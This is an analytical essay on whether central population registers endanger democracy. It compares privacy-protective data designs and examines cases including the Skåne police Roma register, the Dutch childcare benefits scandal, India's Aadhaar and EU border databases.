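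The German app Luca, which recorded visits to restaurants and events, encrypted its data so that nobody could read it unless both the venue and the health office cooperated. After a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, the police wanted to find witnesses. At their request, the health office asked the restaurant to release its data as if a guest had been infected, and the police contacted 21 visitors. The law expressly forbade this, and the prosecutors later admitted that they had had no legal basis. The encryption worked as intended, but it did not prevent the misuse because both keyholders cooperated, even though the health office knew that there was no infection.

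### What a new government could undo

A government that controls both the software and the law can change both. ERR News' *Newspaper editorials* reports an Estonian newspaper's complaint that the interior minister had recently tried to legalise the way police already used licence-plate cameras. No design prevents a parliament from ordering a different one, but the original design can affect whether the change also exposes data collected earlier.

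| Design | Records from before the change | Records from after it |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting, or deleting early | Gone | The state can order their collection |
| Storage on phones | The state needs each phone, or an update that uploads the data | The same update exposes them |
| End-to-end encryption | Readable only on the users' devices | Readable once the company changes the app |
| Sector-specific identifiers | Linkable at once by whoever has the secret key | Linkable |
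| Separate databases | Open as soon as the holders must answer | Open |
| Differential privacy in published tables | The exact records are available at once | Available |

With the first three designs, people are more likely to hear about a change, and they can then stop using the app or phone. Independent researchers can examine an app because it runs on millions of phones, whereas nobody outside a ministry can see what the ministry's servers do. Publishing the source code, as X-Road's developers have done, lets outsiders look for flaws, but it does not prove that a particular server runs the published version.

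For data that a state must keep, the best technical defence is probably to divide control of the decryption keys among several institutions. Suppose any three of five institutions can unlock a register together, and each has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%. If pressure from the interior minister sways either all of them or none, the chance is still 10%. Dividing the keys among five departments of one government therefore adds little protection. Courts, opposition-run regions or institutions abroad would be better keyholders, although a parliament could still order the office that runs the register to copy the data before encrypting them.

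Estonia, which the Soviet Union occupied in 1940, keeps copies of its most important registers in a data centre in Luxembourg so that the state could continue to function after an invasion. To protect the people listed in these registers from an occupier, Estonia would also have to destroy the copies at home before the occupier could seize them, which would require an emergency plan like the one the French commission proposed in 1975.

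### The costs of decentralisation

Advocates of decentralised systems sometimes promise too much. Pournaras (2020) argues in *Decentralization in Digital Societies* that inferring hidden facts about people is infeasible when data stay distributed and under citizens' control. But in his own example, a household's electricity readings alone can reveal what it is watching on television. A landlord or hacker who obtained those readings could make the inference without a central database. Pournaras also says that decentralisation is no panacea, and notes that critics have blamed peer-to-peer networks for security holes and illegal content.

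Splitting data among many small holders also creates more opportunities for mistakes. A town with two computer technicians will usually guard its records less well than a national data centre, and a contractor's unprotected test copy exposed the data of nearly all Austrians. A patient who loses the phone holding the only copy of her medical history may get the wrong treatment. Errors are also harder to correct in decentralised systems, because an error fixed in one database may remain in another. Austria's government could not tell parliament how often ID Austria assigns people somebody else's address or identity. According to Stocker, the government registered 262,081 support cases in 2025 but does not sort them by type.

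For some records, a state can't use the most protective designs, which are early deletion and storage on people's own phones. It has to keep pension contributions for fifty years and land titles for longer. It can choose how many offices hold these records, who has the encryption keys and who checks the access logs, but each of those choices depends on institutions that can refuse the government's demands.

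## Why have some democracies with central registers stayed free?

Denmark and Sweden do almost nothing to make their files hard to link. For decades, each has given every resident one personal number for life, which tax offices, hospitals, schools and banks all use. Yet both rank among the freest countries in the world, which needs explaining if central registers endanger democracy. In the 2025 edition of its ranking, the American organisation Freedom House gave Sweden 99 points out of 100 and Denmark 97.

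### How the Danish and Swedish registers work

Denmark set up its Civil Registration System in 1968. Newborns and immigrants receive a number that appears in every national administrative register, according to *The Danish Nationwide Electrocardiogram (ECG) Cohort*. *Quantifying the relative importance of genetics and environment* reports that in April 2017 the civil register covered 9.85 million people, including many who had died or moved away, and the psychiatric register covered just over one million. Sweden has numbered its residents since 1 January 1947, according to *The establishment and utility of Sweha-Reg*, and its tax agency updates the population register when people are born, marry, move or die.

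Only the population register covers everyone in a single database. Other agencies run their own registers, but the shared number lets them link records by exact matching, with hardly any of the errors that come from matching on names and birth dates. Recent immigrants are an exception. According to *Monitoring the progress towards the elimination of hepatitis B and C*, they usually wait at least three months for a Swedish number, and clinics meanwhile give them temporary numbers that cannot be linked across registers.

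Danish authorities may look people up when their work requires it, and a company that can already identify someone can usually get that person's current address. Sweden is more open. It has had a tradition of public access to official documents since 1766, and anyone can ask the tax agency for a stranger's address or taxable income. Medical records are secret in both countries.

Researchers work under tighter rules than officials. Statistics Sweden replaces each personal number with a code and keeps the key, according to *Neurodevelopmental and psychiatric disorders in females with Turner syndrome*. *Cohort profile and representativeness of participants in the Danish monozygotic twin study* describes how Danish researchers also get no identifying details and reach the data through a secure connection to Statistics Denmark's servers.

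The Danish and Swedish population registers both record where people were born and who their parents are, though neither records ethnicity. An official could use this information to list the children of Iraqi immigrants within minutes. The Danish register also records whether someone belongs to the national church, because members pay a church tax. The first two premises of the argument against central datasets therefore hold in Denmark and Sweden as much as anywhere.

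### What the registers bring

In 2019 a Danish team led by Anders Hviid used linked registers to test whether the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. The team followed 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. Vaccinated children were diagnosed slightly less often than unvaccinated children, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A study that relied on volunteers would probably have missed many parents who distrust vaccines.

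Danish law does not require individual consent for studies based only on registers, so these studies avoid the consent problem that spoiled the Canadian stroke registry. *National cohort study of absolute risk and age-specific incidence* covered all 2,070,904 people born in Denmark between 1966 and 1996 who still lived there at age 15. Another Danish study, *One-year incidence of depression, anxiety, or stress disorders*, linked seven registers, including those on psychiatric treatment, prescriptions and income.

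The registers also help to collect taxes. In an experiment that Henrik Kleven and four colleagues reported in 2011, the Danish tax authority audited thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers. People hid only about 0.3% of the income that employers and banks had already reported under their personal numbers, but roughly 40% of the income that nobody else reported. People who can hide income are often self-employed and may differ from employees in other ways, but the gap is so large that matching tax returns to these reports must explain much of it. The tax authority needs reports from employers and banks for this, but not hospital or church records.

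Having no register can hurt minorities too. Britain has none, and from 2012 its government made landlords, employers and hospitals check people's immigration status. Thousands of people who had arrived legally from the Caribbean before 1973 could not prove it. Officials had destroyed landing cards in 2010 that might have helped them. The Home Office later found that it had removed 83 people from the country who had apparently arrived before 1973. A Danish resident in the same position could have used her entry in the civil register as proof.

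### Sorting people by origin in Denmark

Denmark scores highly for freedom, but some uses of its registers trouble minorities. Under a 2018 law, a housing estate can count as a "parallel society" if more than half of its residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants, and it does badly on measures such as employment and crime. Estates that keep this status for years must cut their share of social family housing to 40%, so some tenants have had to move. The government can identify these estates from register counts without using names, much as block maps showed where Japanese Americans lived in 1942. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law might discriminate based on ethnic origin, but left the final decision to a Danish court.

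Fortune's *Denmark renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024), citing an Amnesty International investigation, reports that the Danish benefits agency runs some 60 algorithms on public databases to look for fraud. One of them, the "Model Abroad", relies in particular on the recipient's nationality. Parliament permitted this use of the data. This is far from persecution, but it shows that a free country can use its registers to treat people differently by origin, openly and under a statute.

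### The Skåne police register

Police in Skåne, in southern Sweden, went further and broke the law. In September 2013 the newspaper Dagens Nyheter revealed that they kept a register of Roma. *Registrering av romer* (2015), a report by Kommissionen mot antiziganism, a government commission on prejudice against Roma, describes two sets of files. An officer began the smaller one, "Conflict, Staffanstorp Roma", in 2011. The larger one, "Travellers", followed later that year and held 4,673 personal numbers with names and addresses, arranged in family trees. It included more than 1,000 children under 15 and dozens of dead people. It did not state its purpose or who was suspected of a crime. About a hundred people could open it, and the system kept no log of who did.

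A police spokesman denied that the register existed. The police confirmed it a day later but insisted that it had nothing to do with ethnicity. The board that supervises police data found the register unlawful, mainly because its purpose was far too vague, but accepted that the police had not listed people solely because they were Roma. Prosecutors charged nobody because they considered the missing logs a fault of the system, for which no individual was criminally responsible. Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman pointed out that the supervisors had learned of the files only from the press.

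The Chancellor of Justice, who handles claims against the Swedish state, offered each person in the register 5,000 kronor. Some never applied because they did not want to tell an authority that they were Roma, or feared ending up in another register. Eleven others sued with the help of Civil Rights Defenders. The Local's *Sweden to pay damages over Roma register* (2017) reports that an appeals court ruled in April 2017 that the police had registered the eleven only because of their ethnicity, and awarded each of them 30,000 kronor. Civil Rights Defenders' *Swedish State to Pay Historic Damages to the Roma Community* (2017) reports that the state then offered everybody in the register the same amount. For 4,673 people that comes to about 140 million kronor, the largest sum Sweden had ever paid over a single event.

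The problem continued. In 2021 the police searched their intelligence files for "zigenare", a Swedish word for Roma that many find insulting, so that they could remove it. Two years later the supervisory board inspected one collection and found the word eleven times, at least once in a document written after the clean-up (Säkerhets- och integritetsskyddsnämnden, *Polisens behandling av känsliga personuppgifter i underrättelseverksamheten*, 2024). It had criticised the same practice in 2017, 2019 and 2022. In December 2023 the board also warned that the purpose of police files on "vulnerable areas" was so vague that officers could register a very large number of people mainly for their connection to a neighbourhood (Säkerhets- och integritetsskyddsnämnden, *Polismyndighetens behandling av personuppgifter i uppgiftssamlingar som rör utsatta områden*, 2023). Supervisors now find such files without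 a newspaper's help, but the police have been slow to change.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. Marriages broke up and families lost their homes. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers took more than 1,600 children from affected parents, though the figure does not show how many would otherwise have stayed at home.

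Nationality helped determine whom officials checked. From 2013 the office used a self-learning model that scored applications on dozens of indicators. According to the Dutch data protection authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), one indicator between March 2016 and October 2018 was whether the applicant was Dutch, and non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be checked manually. Staff investigating organised fraud also routinely asked for applicants' nationalities, including second ones.

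The data came from the population register, which stopped recording a second nationality for newly registered Dutch citizens in January 2014 and stopped passing on existing entries a year later. But the benefits office had its own copy, which still listed more than 1.4 million people with dual nationality in May 2018, as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports. The office did not finish deleting those entries until 30 June 2020.

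People outside the government noticed first. A childminding agency in Eindhoven saw that a tax official was keeping notes on parents with two nationalities. A daycare centre in Almere realised that half of its parents had lost their benefits and that almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds. Both told the data protection authority, according to DutchNews.nl (2019). The broadcaster RTL exposed the wider scandal in 2018. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021 and, in 2022, fined the tax office €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. Such fines mostly move money from one part of the state to another. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and the same prime minister formed the next government.

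Compensation has cost far more. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as victims and awarded them about €40,400 each on average, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). That is almost €1.8 billion before any further damages. But in June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of these parents had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). They had qualified because the office had supposedly stopped their benefits without a warning letter. Its records showed that many had received one, but politicians had blocked staff from consulting those records. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

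Central data were only part of the cause. They influenced which parents the office examined, but the repayment rules and the way officials applied them turned a small error into a ruinous debt. The Dutch state was still using data-driven profiling in May 2026, when a commission on discrimination that the government set up after the scandal called for an end to current uses of the practice, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026).

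### Aadhaar in India

India's Aadhaar system has issued about 1.4 billion twelve-digit numbers since 2010. Its central database holds each person's fingerprints, iris scans, photograph and a few personal details, but not their income, caste or religion. The system gives other databases a common number for each person, and lets an office or shop check whether a fingerprint matches that number.

Supporters expected these checks to stop the theft of subsidised food. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested this in the state of Jharkhand, where shops in randomly chosen areas began to require a fingerprint. Theft did not fall on average. The 23% of recipients who had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less food than before. A later reform used the records of these checks to decide how much grain each shop received. It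 cut theft considerably, but some of the savings came from giving less food to people who were entitled to it. In 2017 an eleven-year-old girl in Jharkhand, Santoshi Kumari, died after officials cancelled her family's ration card, which was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said the girl had starved, while the authorities blamed malaria.

In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one. The government could still require it for benefits and income tax, but banks and phone companies could no longer insist on it, and the authority running the system had to delete records of identity checks after six months instead of five years. Within a year Parliament softened the ruling by letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar with the customer's consent. In January 2025 the government also let other companies use the checks for services "in the public interest".

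In 2015 Indian officials also began comparing Aadhaar with the voter rolls, until the Supreme Court stopped them. Many voters in the state of Telangana were missing from the rolls in 2018, though it is disputed how many of them had been removed because of the comparison. A 2021 law allowed the link again, formally on a voluntary basis. During a large revision of the rolls in 2025, the Supreme Court told the election commission to accept Aadhaar as proof of identity, though not of citizenship. The commission extended that revision to nine more states and three territories from November. India has had a data protection law since 2023, but rules issued in November 2025 delay most of its obligations until May 2027, and the government can exempt its own agencies.

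Indian courts and newspapers have done less to limit Aadhaar than Swedish courts and newspapers did to limit the Skåne police. After a reporter for The Tribune bought access to Aadhaar details for 500 rupees in 2018, the authority that runs Aadhaar filed a police complaint that named her.

### The EU's border databases

A 2019 EU law connects databases of people who, with few exceptions, cannot vote in the countries that use them. A shared repository will combine identity data from several systems, and police may search it to identify someone if their national law permits.

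One of them, Eurodac, began in 2003 as a store of fingerprints used to determine which country should handle an asylum claim. Police gained access in 2015 to investigate serious crime. Under rules that took effect in June 2026, Eurodac also holds face images, and countries must register children from the age of six instead of fourteen. Legislators publicly debated and voted on each step of this function creep, but the people in the database had no vote.

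Another system records the faces, fingerprints and border crossings of visitors from outside the EU. Countries began using it in October 2025 and had until April 2026 to introduce it everywhere. According to the consultancy TechGDPR, the EU planned to add ETIAS, an online travel permit for visitors who need no visa, in autumn 2026. ETIAS will compare each application with risk indicators built from age, sex, nationality, home town, education and occupation. EU law expressly allows ETIAS to use nationality, although the Dutch authority had fined the finance minister for using it in a risk model. Nationality is more relevant at a border than in a childcare claim, since it already determines who needs a visa. Still, a traveller from a country with a poor record may face extra checks because of what other people did.

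Foreigners have some protection. They can ask to see their data and go to court, and the EU has an independent data protection supervisor. In January 2025 the supervisor reprimanded the border agency Frontex for passing data from interviews with migrants to the police agency Europol without checking whether each transfer was necessary. The reprimand was a check on Frontex, although it came after years of transfers.

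### Which explanations survive?

Small size does little to explain why some democracies with central registers have stayed free. The Skåne register arose in Sweden, a country of ten million people, and Rwanda and the occupied Netherlands were small too. A small country may find its registers easier to supervise, but it can also search them faster.

Trust is a weak explanation as well. Danes and Swedes trust their governments more than most people do, which helps to explain why they accept the registers. But trust may result from decent government as much as cause it, and it can keep people from looking for misuse. Sweden's Roma trusted the police much less than other Swedes did, with good reason, because the police kept a register of them.

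Limits on access explain this better, because Sweden allows a comparison within one country. Researchers and the Skåne police worked under the same courts, newspapers and governments, and used the same personal numbers. The police had a shared folder with no purpose and no log. Researchers received coded data for an approved purpose, and their work has led to no similar scandal. The comparison is imperfect, because police officers have far more reason than researchers to look for particular people.

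Courts and journalists stopped misuse in Sweden and the Netherlands only after it had begun. It took about two years for a newspaper to expose the Skåne files, and much longer for anyone to grasp the scale of the Dutch scandal. Elections helped less, because Roma can vote in Sweden but are too few to change a government. Elections offer even less protection to people in the EU's databases, most of whom have no vote, and the limits on access to those databases have kept loosening.

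Denmark and Sweden may simply have been lucky. Since the registers began, neither country has had a government that wanted to persecute a minority. Sweden's personal identity number is almost 80 years old and Denmark's is 58, so together they have gone about 138 years without a campaign to intern, expel or kill a listed group. Even if the risk of such a campaign were 1% a year in each country, there would be a 25% chance that neither would have had one. Adding Norway and Finland would help less than it seems, because they were peaceful over the same decades for many of the same reasons.

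Hungary comes closer to a test. After 2010 its government weakened the constitutional court and removed the data protection commissioner. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that the government had used contact details collected through Covid vaccine registration to send messages supporting the ruling party's election campaign. Weaker institutions thus led to misuse of public data, but for propaganda rather than arrests. One country over a dozen years is weak evidence either way.

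### Storage or institutions?

The harm in these cases depended much more on what officials were allowed to do with data, whether anyone checked, and what happened to people after a mistake than on where the data were stored. The Skåne police built their register in a local folder, and the Dutch benefits office used its own copy of a field that the central register had stopped sharing. In India, the rule denying food to anyone without a working number did more harm than the fingerprint database.

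However, all of these governments faced courts that could rule against them. If the courts stop working, how data is stored matters far more, because it determines how many people a new government can find and how soon. The Skåne police listed fewer than 5,000 people in two years, but a hostile Swedish government could use the population register to list, in an afternoon, everybody with a parent from a given country. It could change any access rules that stood in its way. In *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis*, Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues (2023) likewise see no technical obstacle to the Estonian government using its identity system as it chooses, even illegally.

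A register is hard to delete once public services depend on it, which weakens the argument that a democracy in trouble could delete the data in time. Denmark could not destroy its civil register without halting pensions, taxes and hospital care. In Britain, the coalition that took office in May 2010 abolished the previous government's new identity register and had its hard drives shredded by February 2011, but that register covered only some thousands of people and no public service depended on it.

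Removing even a small part of a database can take years. The Dutch benefits office kept holding second nationalities for almost six and a half years after the population register had stopped recording new ones. By contrast, Hungary's government, elected in April 2010, had a new constitution in force by January 2012. If those speeds are typical, a country that waits until its institutions are failing will be too late to clean up its databases. It can decide much earlier which facts it needs to record. Denmark's civil register, for example, records who belongs to the national church, but Danish hospitals would work just as well without that information.
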